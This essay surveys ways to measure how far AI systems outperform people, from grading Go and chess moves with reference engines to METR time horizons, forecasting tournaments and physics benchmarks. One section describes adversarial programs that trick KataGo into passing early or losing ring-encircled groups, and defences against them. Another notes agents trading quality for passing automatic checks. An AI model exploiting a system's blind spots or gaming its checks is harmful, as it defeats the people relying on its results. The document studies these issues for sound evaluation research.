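In the earlier example, the program loses 0.10 points per move and its opponent loses 0.30, but the program gives up so much of its 24-point margin that the two look equal. Suppose it starts to play slackly only when it leads by 10 points, which happens on average after 50 moves by each side. If the grader stops there, the program has lost 5 points and its opponent 15, which gives the correct averages of 0.10 and 0.30.

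It is unknown when the slack moves began, so the cutoff has to be cautious. It should also depend on win probability and not on the size of the lead, because a lead that is unsafe at move 40 can be decisive at move 250. With a cutoff in points, the lead can also shrink until the position counts again. In the example, the program's lead would fall below the cutoff as it shrank from 24 points to half a point, and the last of the slack moves would count as errors. Guid and Bratko's limit of two pawns has the same weakness in principle.

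A stricter cutoff discards more of the game. If the standard deviation of the result is 6 points and the uncertainty falls steadily as the game goes on, the program in the example reaches a 90 per cent chance of winning after about 33 moves by each side. The grader would then have to discard almost three quarters of the moves. The remaining moves would come mostly from the opening, where professionals rely heavily on preparation, and could not be used to rate either player's endgame.

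Even so, the remaining moves can be very informative. Sixty such games would provide nearly 2,000 moves by each player. If errors on different moves are independent, the difference of 0.20 points per move would be uncertain by about 0.02 either way. Over 120 moves, that is a lead of 24 points, give or take about 3.

This calculation depends on two generous assumptions. The engine has to evaluate the opening without a systematic bias towards either player, and both players have to keep making errors at the same rate for the rest of the game. If either assumption is wrong, collecting more games would not correct the resulting error.

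The grader should also pool the moves from all the games before calculating the average. Games that end early because of a few large mistakes have very high error rates but few moves, so averaging the games' separate rates would give them too much weight and exaggerate the lead.

### Scaling the errors

Regan and Haworth's scaling keeps more of the moves and gives less weight to errors by a player who is far ahead or behind. It works well for the people whose games they used to develop it, but slack moves still count. A move that cuts an advantage from three pawns to two counts as 0.29, compared with 0.69 for one that cuts it from one pawn to zero. Regan wrote that a hundredth of a pawn seemed to matter five times as much at an advantage of 0.20 pawns as at 1.00. The formula makes it matter only 1.7 times as much, so it may discount too little.

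Scaling alone also can't reveal a lead that the winner gave back. It discounts the opponent's errors in a lopsided position as much as the winner's slack moves. If a lead grows to 24 points and then shrinks to half a point, the scaled gains and losses cancel almost completely, whatever scale the grader uses.

How errors change with the lead can still reveal slack play. People's errors grow gradually as the game moves away from equality. A program built only to win should lose few points per move while the result is in doubt, then abruptly lose more once the win is nearly certain. A graph of its average error against win probability would show where to put the cutoff. If its errors rose gradually instead, they would more likely come from misjudging positions than from ignoring the score.

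### Counting points while the game is open

A third method uses win probability to decide which positions count, then measures the errors in those positions in points. A point keeps roughly the same meaning throughout the game, unlike a percentage, and the total error can be compared with a handicap in stones or komi. This is the most promising method for measuring how far ahead a Go program is.

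Grading by points still misjudges moves when a player gives up points for safety. In the earlier example of a safe and a greedy line, it would count the program's choice of the safe line as an 8-point loss, although that choice raises the chance of winning from 89.4 to 97.7 per cent.

The grader can solve this by converting the change in win probability into points. After the safe move, the opponent would need 0.75 points of extra komi to bring the program's chance down to 89.4 per cent, its chance after the greedy move. The greedy move therefore loses 0.75 points, while the safe move loses none. KataGo could do this conversion by evaluating a position at several values of komi. The grader would still have to leave out decided positions, because when the win is almost certain, a tiny error in the estimated probability corresponds to several points.

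If a program still runs, a grader doesn't have to rely on old games. They could choose a few hundred positions, adjust the komi to make each one even, and ask the program and several professionals for one move in each. The program would have no lead to give away, and everyone would face the same problems, as in Regan's fixed set. The professionals could have as much thinking time as in a serious game. The test would show how much each player loses per move when every point matters, though not whether a player can carry out a long plan.

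AlphaGo cannot take such a test, but the records of Master's 60 games are public. A grader could use KataGo to find when each game stopped being competitive and compare how much each side's moves had lost by then. The result would describe only Master's lead in fast play, but it would be a better estimate than the 3.3 points by which Master won the games that went to a count.

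## How far can the grading engine itself be trusted?

Grading Master's 60 games with KataGo would be fair only if KataGo's evaluations are more accurate than Master's were. The same problem arises in chess, where Regan and Haworth wanted a reference engine far enough ahead of the best humans to serve as a "relatively omniscient" guide. When they presented their method in 2011, they put the required lead at 200 to 400 Elo points.

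Regan and Haworth's engine, Rybka 3, did not have that lead over the strongest players they graded. Larry Kaufman, who helped design it, thought it would play at about 2750 at a search depth of 14. Regan and Haworth used depth 13, where they put its strength at 2650 to 2700. By their rule, it could grade players rated up to somewhere between 2250 and 2500, but they also used it on players rated 2700.

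The method still gave sensible ratings because it was calibrated on players of known strength. If Rybka wrongly counts 0.02 pawns of error per move against a typical 2700 player, that amount is already included in the figure that the formula converts into 2700. The calibration stops helping when a player is stronger than the engine, because improvements on Rybka's choices then count as mistakes. In the extreme case, Rybka's own moves would show no errors if graded by its own evaluations at the same depth, and the formula would rate it at 3571, about 900 points above its estimated strength.

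### When agreement passes for quality

Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, objected to Guid and Bratko's ranking of the champions on the grounds that Crafty would come first in any ranking based on its own evaluations. Stronger engines would tend to appear in reverse order of strength, because the stronger an engine is, the less it plays like Crafty. Crafty also penalized some of the champions' best moves. It deducted 0.41 pawns from Bobby Fischer for a rook capture against Bent Larsen that was the only clear win, and more than two pawns from Garry Kasparov for a crushing bishop move against Nigel Short that was not among Crafty's top 20.

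Readers had also objected that Crafty was weaker than the players it graded, and Guid and Bratko answered them with a formula. Suppose a player finds the best move with probability p and the engine finds it with probability q. If each position also has n inferior moves that attract equal shares of the mistakes, player and engine choose the same move with probability

p′ = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) / n

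A player and the engine agree when both are right or both make the same mistake. If the engine is right 70 per cent of the time and each position has ten inferior moves, players who are right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time will agree with it in 63.3, 56.6 and 49.9 per cent of positions. Agreement ranks the players correctly, even though two of them are better than the engine, but it shrinks the differences between them by a third.

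The formula assumes that the player and the engine make their mistakes independently. If the weakest player is a program related to the engine and makes the same choice as the engine, right or wrong, in more than 27 per cent of positions, it scores higher than the strongest player.

A small experiment suggests that such resemblances between related engines are real. In December 2017, DeepMind released ten games from the 100-game match in which AlphaZero beat Stockfish without losing a game. Regan graded them with two conventional engines and posted the results in the comments under *Truth From Zero?* (2017).

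| Reference engine | AlphaZero's moves matched | Stockfish's moves matched | AlphaZero's average error | Stockfish's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo 11.2 | 59.5% | 68.5% | 0.019 | 0.027 |
| Stockfish 8, on weaker hardware | 57.2% | 72.1% | 0.023 | 0.024 |

AlphaZero won all ten games against Stockfish, yet both grading engines agreed with Stockfish's moves more often than with AlphaZero's. AlphaZero did have the lower average error, but its lead almost disappears when a copy of Stockfish does the grading. Regan thought ten games were too few for firm conclusions, and DeepMind had picked them by hand.

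Go programs resemble one another too. Leela Zero chose the same reply that AlphaGo had played in its fourth game against Lee Sedol, which Hassabis had called a mistake. KataGo would probably miss some of Master's errors because it would make the same ones. It is less likely to share a professional's errors, so its grades would exaggerate Master's lead. Where Master found a better move than KataGo, the bias would instead reduce the measured lead.

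Such biases matter less for a broad ranking than for comparing closely matched players. When Guid and Bratko later repeated their analysis with three stronger engines, the broad order of the champions held. Capablanca finished ahead of Max Euwe, and Euwe ahead of Steinitz, with every engine at every depth. But Crafty always put Anatoly Karpov ahead of Kasparov, while Rybka 3 reversed them and also rated Fischer much higher than Crafty did.

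The size of the errors varied considerably from one engine to another. In a position from a 1914 game between Emanuel Lasker and Capablanca, ten engine versions, all searching 12 plies, gave evaluations from +0.20 to −0.35, a spread more than five times Capablanca's average error. Deeper searches do not necessarily bring the evaluations closer together. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* points out that an evaluation partly reflects how clearly an engine detects an advantage, so it can keep rising with depth. In won positions, this makes every move except the engine's top choice look like a larger error.

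A weak engine can therefore show which of two players is stronger, as long as the gap in strength is large and neither player is related to the engine. Estimating the size of the gap requires an engine with accurate scores.

### Marking engines against known answers

In some positions a computer can calculate the correct result exactly, so researchers can check an engine's answers against it. Husna and Müller did this for Go in *Analysing KataGo*, using endgame puzzles. Walls of safe stones divide the board into small separate fights, which an exact solver can analyse one at a time before combining the results. In the original puzzles, White moves first and wins by half a point with correct play, so White loses the game by giving up a single point.

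The hardest set consisted of 22 puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go. KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58 per cent of them without search, and in 74 per cent with 100 passes of search. The same short search found a winning move in 98 per cent of 126 positions from games that the solver had played perfectly. Most of these positions offer several winning moves. But small error rates add up over a game. When KataGo played such positions out against the solver, with 500 passes per move, it kept the win in 90.8 per cent of them. It kept every win in another, easier set.

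More search did not reliably help. The strong network's success rate first rose and then fell as Husna and Müller increased the search to 102,400 passes. In one puzzle, KataGo chose a winning move after about 1,600 passes but switched to a losing one in longer searches. In another, where only one move wins, it gave no move more than a 40 per cent chance, even after 200,000 passes.

KataGo was also better at finding a winning move than at finding the most valuable one. In the positions from perfect games where one kind of move was clearly worth the most, it found a winning move 98 per cent of the time but the most valuable one only 85 per cent. In the easier set, the figures were 100 and 74 per cent. Grading by points requires the engine to distinguish the most valuable move from others that also win.

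These puzzles are a severe test because an error of a single point can make the answer wrong. An engine that is off by a point in the endgame can still measure a lead of 14 or 28 points, but it cannot determine whether the loser of a half-point game had a winning line near the end.

Chess endgame tablebases give the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces, including wins that take more than 500 moves. *Analysing KataGo* summarises a test in which Haque and colleagues compared Leela Chess Zero's moves with these tables. More training and deeper search both produced more correct moves, but a short search sometimes replaced the network's correct choice with a wrong one. Some endings with only five pieces were much too hard for the strongest network, even with a deep search. Engines can look up positions this small, but no table exists for positions with 30 pieces.

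The same paper also describes a case from Awari, a game in which players sow and capture seeds. Researchers had assumed that the two best programs, Marvin and Softwari, were almost perfect. When Romein and Bal solved the game, they found that the programs had played correct moves only 82 and 87 per cent of the time.

Experts can also agree on a wrong answer for a long time. For decades, most analysts of Go on a 7-by-7 board thought that Black should win by 9 points under Japanese rules. According to KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021), the correct margin is probably 8, because nearly everyone had missed a clever cut by White. A research team's program had found the critical moves in 2011, but the team did not realise that these moves changed the result.

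KataGo misjudged one of the important variations in ordinary analysis. The error came to light only when its developers built an opening book that followed the lines much further, and they still do not consider the result proved. If one point could go unnoticed for so long on a board with 49 intersections, many more may go unnoticed on a board with 361.

### How much room is left above the engines?

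No solver can grade a whole game of chess or Go on a full board, so people have tried to estimate how far the best engines are from perfect play. The rating formula gives 3571 for a player with no errors, and Regan concluded in 2012 that perfect play is rated below 3600, at least when errors are measured by Rybka 3's evaluations. But by that measure, Rybka's own moves would get the same rating. Regan also fitted the formula to players rated 2200 to 2700, so the estimate extrapolates almost 900 points past the data.

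Newer data give inconsistent estimates. University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), notes from Regan's seminar, extends several such lines. For tournaments in the second half of 2024, average error reaches zero at a rating of 3193, below the ratings of existing engines. The share of moves that match the engine's first choice reaches 100 per cent above 5000. But strong engines choose the same move only about 75 per cent of the time, and the line passes that level between 3500 and 4000, which Regan finds more plausible. The engine used for all these data plays at only about 3100 to 3200, and Regan warns that its measurements become noise above 3100.

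Regan also argues from draws. Suppose an engine scores at least 25 per cent against every possible opponent. By the Elo formula, no opponent can then be rated more than 400 × log₁₀(0.75/0.25), or 191 points, above it. Regan thinks Stockfish 17 may already meet this condition in slow games, which would put perfect play no higher than the 3800s. The engine would have to vary its moves slightly at random, since an opponent who knew its moves in advance could prepare a winning line and repeat it.

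The ceiling depends on assumed scores, which nobody can test because the opponents don't exist. In 2012, Regan supposed that Vladimir Kramnik, rated 2800, could draw one game in 50 against anyone, a score of 1 per cent, which puts the ceiling at about 3600. In 2017, Regan assumed that Stockfish, then rated 3226 on TCEC's list, would score 10 to 15 per cent, which gives a similar ceiling of 3530 to 3610. Another list rated Stockfish above 3400, and using that rating would have raised the ceiling by nearly 200 points.

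Other extrapolations go much higher. Jeremy Rutman drew a straight line through the draw rates of humans and engines that reaches 100 per cent at a rating of 5,237. In 2013, Ferreira estimated that each extra ply of search was worth about 66 points to the engine Houdini, which played at 2,894 with a 20-ply search. If the gain per ply stayed constant, a search of 80 plies, the length of a 40-move game, would bring it to 6,872. A search of 128 plies, about the average length of a game between computers, would bring it to more than 10,000.

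We can also put an upper bound on the rating of perfect play without a trend line. If chess is a draw with correct play, a player who picks at random among three sensible moves, at least one of which is always sound, will draw a 40-move game with a perfect opponent at least once in 3⁴⁰ attempts on average. The gap between them is therefore at most about 7,750 rating points. Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at 2882, is surely stronger than this random player, so perfect play is rated below about 10,600.

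The estimates differ so much mainly because they rest on different assumptions about draws. The ceiling is close to today's engines if an imperfect engine can usually hold a perfect one to a draw, but thousands of points above them if extra search keeps adding wins at the same rate. The high draw rates between top engines in balanced openings support the lower estimates, but those engines play in similar ways and may miss the same chances.

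People also mean different things by perfect play, and two perfect players could have very different ratings. A player who never turns a draw into a loss, but otherwise picks moves at random, would often end up in bad positions that are just good enough to hold, and Stockfish would have little trouble drawing. A player who chose, among the sound moves, the ones most likely to make Stockfish err would do much better. Riis made a similar point about the champions. No drawing move is objectively better than another, so the best choice depends on the opponent.

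In Go, an engine's distance from perfect play can be expressed in points. Nate Morse told Lantz that KataGo is within one stone of perfection, or about 14 points, and perhaps within the 7 points of komi, because neither side can gain much when KataGo plays itself or other top programs. This is weak evidence, because two programs that misjudge a position in the same way will not exploit the error. Morse also assumed a perfect opponent with no special knowledge of KataGo's weaknesses.

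If the margin has a standard deviation of 8 points, as estimated above for strong engines, a player who is even one stone (14 points) stronger wins 96 per cent of games. Spread over 120 moves, 14 points is about 0.12 per move, more than the 0.06 to 0.09 points per move by which Shin Jinseo trailed KataGo in the two games he won. A reference engine's errors could therefore be larger than the difference it is supposed to measure. They would cancel only if they affected both players equally.

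### A flaw that ordinary games don't reveal

Regan's draw argument requires a respectable score against every opponent. KataGo clearly fails this condition, because it usually loses to the attacking programs mentioned earlier. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes how these programs played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. When they searched ahead, they used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

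The first attacking program tricked KataGo into passing too early, and the researchers prevented this with a simple rule. The next one learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 search passes per move, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. At ten million search passes, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still won 36 of 50 games.

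KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. A grader who relied on KataGo would have thrown out the moves that decided the game, because the estimate showed it as already won.

Humans can use the same method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of their online games, without help from a computer. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine stones. KataGo can give professionals two stones, but if such wins were typical, the break-even handicap would put this player about nine stones above it.

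KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with these rings. By May 2023, the original attacking program had almost stopped winning. After more training, the attacking program won 47 per cent of its games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 passes.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one of these two, they alternately trained an attacking program to find new weaknesses and KataGo to resist it, over nine rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program around a transformer, in case the flaw came from KataGo's type of network. The table shows how often newly trained attacking programs won by capturing rings.

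| Defence | Passes per move by the defending program | Games won by the attacking program |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against attacks the program had already encountered, and they made new ones harder. One new attacking program won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round version at 512 passes, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Still, none of the defences stopped every new attack. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. An attack exploiting this flaw won 91 per cent of games at 512 passes but did worse against deeper searches.

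The transformer result suggests that the new type of network KataGo adopted in 2026 will not remove the flaw by itself. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes the flaw, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. Morse believes that KataGo has many other weaknesses, though most are probably harder for humans to understand.

A program can have such a weakness and still be far ahead of every professional, because a rating averages over the games people play. At a gap of 1,000 Elo points, the stronger side loses about 0.3 per cent of its games. If a fatal ring arose by accident once in 10,000 games, it would add only 0.01 percentage points to that loss rate, too little to show in any rating. But an opponent who can force such a ring in nine games out of ten will win at least 90 per cent of the time. KataGo's advantage over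 professionals who play ordinary Go is therefore a poor guide to its results against an opponent who knows where to attack.

The flaw matters for grading old games only if similar positions occurred in them. Master's opponents had no reason to build such rings, since Wang and colleagues published the method almost six years later. A grader could check the 60 games for such rings by hand, and set aside positions where engines of different designs give very different evaluations. The grader could also repeat the analysis with several generations of KataGo. If the estimate of Master's lead kept changing as the engine improved, it would reflect KataGo's errors as well as the players'.

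## How can the advantage of AI systems be measured outside games?

Most tests of AI systems outside games record only whether the system passed, such as whether its code satisfied the automatic checks or its answer matched the key. Suppose the quality of a system's work varies around a mean μ with a standard deviation σ, and a task requires quality T. The system passes with probability Φ((μ − T)/σ). This is the formula for AlphaGo's chance of winning, with T in place of zero. A system whose mean is three standard deviations above T has a 93 per cent chance of passing 50 such tasks in a row. A system whose mean is six standard deviations above T would almost certainly pass them all too, so the test could not distinguish the two systems.

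Some real tests no longer show clearly how far ahead an AI system is. In October 2026, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate on such problems is 89 to 99.95 per cent. If we treat the problems as opponents in the Elo formula, that range puts Astra between 370 and 1,320 points above them.

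Training adds to the difficulty. A system that developers reward only for passing automatic checks gets no extra reward for clearer code or a more useful solution, just as AlphaGo got none for winning by 20 points. Consistent with this, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the performance of AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks, drops substantially when the grading covers the whole piece of work and not only what an algorithm can score.

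The drop in quality could occur because the agent isn't rewarded for quality or because it can't do better. SAI's developers separated these two explanations in Go by changing the program's objective. An equivalent experiment would reward a coding agent for overall quality as well as for passing tests. If quality rose and the pass rate held steady, the agent had been sacrificing quality without gaining a higher pass rate.

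### Raising the difficulty

A tester can also make the tasks harder until the system fails half of them, much as Go players look for the break-even handicap. METR measures difficulty by the time a skilled person needs. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

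P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and b sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The system's time horizon, h, is the task length at which that chance is one half. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula. If b is 1, a task a tenth as long as the horizon corresponds to an opponent rated 400 points below the system.

Public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, using a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. With b = 1, a system with a 27-hour horizon would complete 80 per cent of tasks that take people 6 hours and 45 minutes, and 99 per cent of those that take 16 minutes.

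A single curve hides a lot of variation among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it solved about a third on every attempt, another third on none, and the rest on some.

A system with a 27-hour horizon finishes half of the tasks that take people 27 hours. METR averages only people's successful attempts to get those times, so the horizon doesn't mean that the system is better than the people who set them. A direct comparison needs both to attempt the same tasks under similar conditions. Kinniment and colleagues report that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

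### When the human times run out

Timing people on longer tasks soon becomes too expensive. Two human attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialists' work. In January, METR (2026) released a suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others.

The strongest models began to pass nearly every task in the suite. If a system solves all ten of the longest tasks in a suite, each of which takes people 16 hours, we can be 95 per cent confident that its horizon is above 46 hours, assuming b = 1 and independent results. These results set no upper bound on the horizon, just as Master's 60 straight wins set no upper bound on its rating.

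The estimates become imprecise well before a system passes every task. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later labelled all measurements above 16 hours on the task suite it used unreliable.

Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty and can bias the horizon up or down. Noise in the times flattens the fitted curve, and for a model that passes most of the suite, a flatter curve reaches 50 per cent at a longer task length. METR (2026) estimated in a March analysis that correcting for this noise could cut the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, but could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60 per cent. Failed human attempts matter too, because a task that many people failed is harder than its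 average time suggests. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting these failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

The growth rate is much more reliable than the horizons themselves. An error that doubles every horizon leaves the doubling time unchanged, and in ErnestScribbler's variations the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. An error that grows with task length, however, would affect the growth rate. For instance, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and real growth would be faster than measured growth. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

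A task that nobody can finish has no human completion time. *BRIDGE* (2026) offers one way to extend the scale to such tasks. It estimates each task's difficulty from which models solve it, relates difficulty to human time on tasks that people have done, and uses that relation to infer human times for other tasks from the models' results alone. For tasks beyond human ability, the inferred time would no longer describe how long people take. A "500-hour task" would be one that is as hard for models as the relation predicts for 500 hours of human work, assuming the relation continues unchanged.

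Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises as the time a task takes humans goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. *BRIDGE*, by contrast, assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

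### A margin in forecasting

Forecasting tournaments record a margin on every question. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots, combining each team's predictions into one. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's head-to-head score is

100 × ln(p/q)

where p and q are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. If the bots said 60 per cent, the professionals said 70 per cent, and the event occurred, the bots score −15.4.

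This kind of score gives forecasters no reason to ease off, because they maximise their expected score by reporting their true probabilities as accurately as possible, and every improvement raises it. Events settle the questions, so the method doesn't need a reference stronger than the forecasters and could still measure the lead of a system that had overtaken every human.

The table gives the results Ben Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column converts each score, as if every question had been yes-or-no, into how much more probability the professionals gave to the actual outcome, as a geometric average.

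| Season | Bot team's average score | Professionals' extra probability |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 12% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 19% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The professionals' lead of 0.26 points in summer 2026 is far too small to distinguish from luck. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either side could really be ahead by up to about 6 points. Metaculus would need roughly 600 times as many questions to establish a lead that small. The fall from 20 points is much more certain. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion from a separate benchmark.

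Counting wins would have made the professionals' lead look larger. Metaculus reports that in the spring tournament they had the better score on 64 per cent of the 99 shared questions, which is equivalent to a gap of 100 Elo points. Two equal teams would produce a split that uneven less than once in 100 tournaments. But the bots won by more when they won, so the average was close to even. The professionals' frequent narrow wins look a little like AlphaGo's. Unlike AlphaGo, the professionals were trying to score as many points as possible, so their small margin is better evidence of a small lead.

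The average also combined results that differed by question type. The bots trailed by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 on multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.47 on questions with a numerical answer. There were only 9 multiple-choice questions and 21 continuous numerical ones, so these differences may not hold in a larger sample.

Close scores can also hide a difference in ability, because the future is partly unpredictable. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 65 per cent loses an average of only 0.56 points to one who says 70, and no forecast does better on average than 70. Two forecasters near that limit will score almost the same even if one finds the right probability far more easily. Draws narrow the gap between chess engines in a similar way. Metaculus could widen the gap between forecasters by choosing questions where research makes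 a large difference, or by limiting the time for research.

### Handicaps in time, tools and numbers

The closest counterpart to handicap stones would be to give people and AI systems different amounts of time, money, computation or help until they perform equally. METR came close to this in 2024 with *RE-Bench*, in which Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues had human experts and AI agents work on the same open-ended research engineering problems and compared their scores under several time limits. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. With eight hours, the people were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

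The break-even time limit was therefore a little under eight hours for the agents of 2024. A test with only one time limit would have shown a large lead for one side or the other, but not how the lead changed with the time limit. Both sides always had the same amount of time, so the study did not measure how large a head start the weaker side needed. To measure that, the experimenters could have fixed the people's time at 32 hours and varied the agents' time or computing budget until the scores matched. Today's agents are much stronger, so the break-even point has probably moved a long way or disappeared.

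Metaculus has varied the number of bots forecasting against a team of professionals. In spring 2026 the best single bot trailed the professionals by 4.51 points, and teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2. Adding many weaker bots made the result worse. In summer the ten best bots were almost level with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08 points.

Metaculus could also measure the professionals' advantage by shrinking their team until it only breaks even with ten bots. It already has all the forecasts it would need. The resulting team size, seven or three professionals for example, would be easier to interpret than a quarter of a point on a logarithmic scale. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in summer 2026, down from nine in spring.

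When Chandra and colleagues cut off web search, Astra's score fell from 49 to 46 out of 50, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 46 both with and without it. GLM 5.3, an openly available model, rose from 21 to 26, though each system made only one run and the difference could be chance. At least one problem uses notation from a background paper, and a human could not have started it without that paper. The size of a handicap depends on who gives it, as with the missing knight in chess. Losing web search would hurt a physicist far more than it hurt the models, which seem to have memorised much of the literature.

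The same study suggests a very large difference in cost. Astra spent an average of $2.33 per problem, while a world expert would need up to about a day for a typical one, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. These figures do not establish a break-even handicap, because Chandra and colleagues neither timed a group of physicists on the full set nor reduced Astra's budget until its performance fell to the physicists' level. More time also would not give a physicist Astra's breadth. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems.

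### When the answer key is wrong

A computer can check answers to all 50 physics problems against the key, but people wrote the key. Chandra and colleagues at first marked Astra wrong on several more problems. When they checked with the experts who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answers matched every corrected solution. If four such errors had stayed in the key, a flawless system would have scored 46 out of 50, the same as Opus 5.5.

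This is the same problem as with the reference engine, and it probably affects other tests too. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert re-grading revealed broken evaluations and showed that leading physics benchmarks are nearly saturated. The gap between a system's score and 100 per cent may then reflect errors in the answer key more than errors by the system.

Re-examining only the answers marked wrong can introduce its own bias. If Astra and an expert made the same mistake, the answer would count as correct and nobody would re-examine it. Two independent solvers are unlikely to reach the same wrong number, but some of the experts had used AI tools to solve the problems. Their solutions could share errors with the systems under test, just as related chess engines share errors with each other.

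Physics answers are still easier to judge than Go positions, because an expert who can't easily produce a calculation can often check one, or find the faulty step in their own work once another answer casts doubt on it. The judge therefore doesn't have to be as strong as the system. Astra's one remaining failure is harder to interpret. The problem gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it, but the intended solution didn't strictly follow the terms of the question. None of the five systems solved it.

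An AI system's advantage is much harder to measure on work without a checkable answer. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The judges' verdicts are good evidence while the models are clearly weaker than the judges, but they would become unreliable if a model's judgment grew better than theirs.

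### Finding errors without knowing the answer

A tester can sometimes show that a system is wrong without knowing the right answer, by finding answers that contradict one another. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed this approach for systems stronger than their judges in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). In their tests, a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and GPT-4 forecast that some sports records would get worse over time, which is impossible.

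Probabilities are especially easy to check. If a model gives an event a 60 per cent chance of happening and a 55 per cent chance of not happening, the two forecasts must be off by at least 15 percentage points between them, whatever the true probability is. A later paper by Paleka, Tramèr and colleagues, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), measures such contradictions by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. In this example, a trader could charge 60 cents for a promise to pay one dollar if the event happens, and 55 cents for a promise to pay one dollar if it doesn't. The trader takes in $1.15, pays out one dollar in either case, and keeps 15 cents.

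The researchers found that more consistent models also tended to make more accurate forecasts, as measured once the outcomes were known. This makes consistency checks useful for questions that will take years to resolve, but they can't replace scoring forecasts against outcomes, because a system can be consistent and wrong. A forecaster that answers 50 per cent to every question passes the check that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening add up to 100 per cent, though it would fail checks that combine several events.

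These checks give a lower bound on a system's errors. They could show that a system is further ahead of people only if people answered the same questions and greater consistency still meant greater accuracy beyond the human level. The second condition can't be assumed. The checks are more useful for checking a judge. For example, when KataGo's two ways of valuing the same head start disagree, a grader can tell that KataGo's estimates are imprecise without knowing the true value.

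### No common unit and no fixed rules

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no good vertical axis, meaning a scale on which each step always represents the same improvement. A test can often show that one model is better than another, but calling the difference "a big leap" or one model "twice as good" requires more than a ranking. A handicap stone is worth a fairly stable number of points, but an hour of human work has no stable value, as Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows.

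Go's rules also combine fighting, opening judgment and endgame technique into a single result. Outside games, nothing determines how much weight each ability should get. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a system can be far ahead of people in one kind of work and behind in another. Its overall advantage therefore depends on the mix of tasks.

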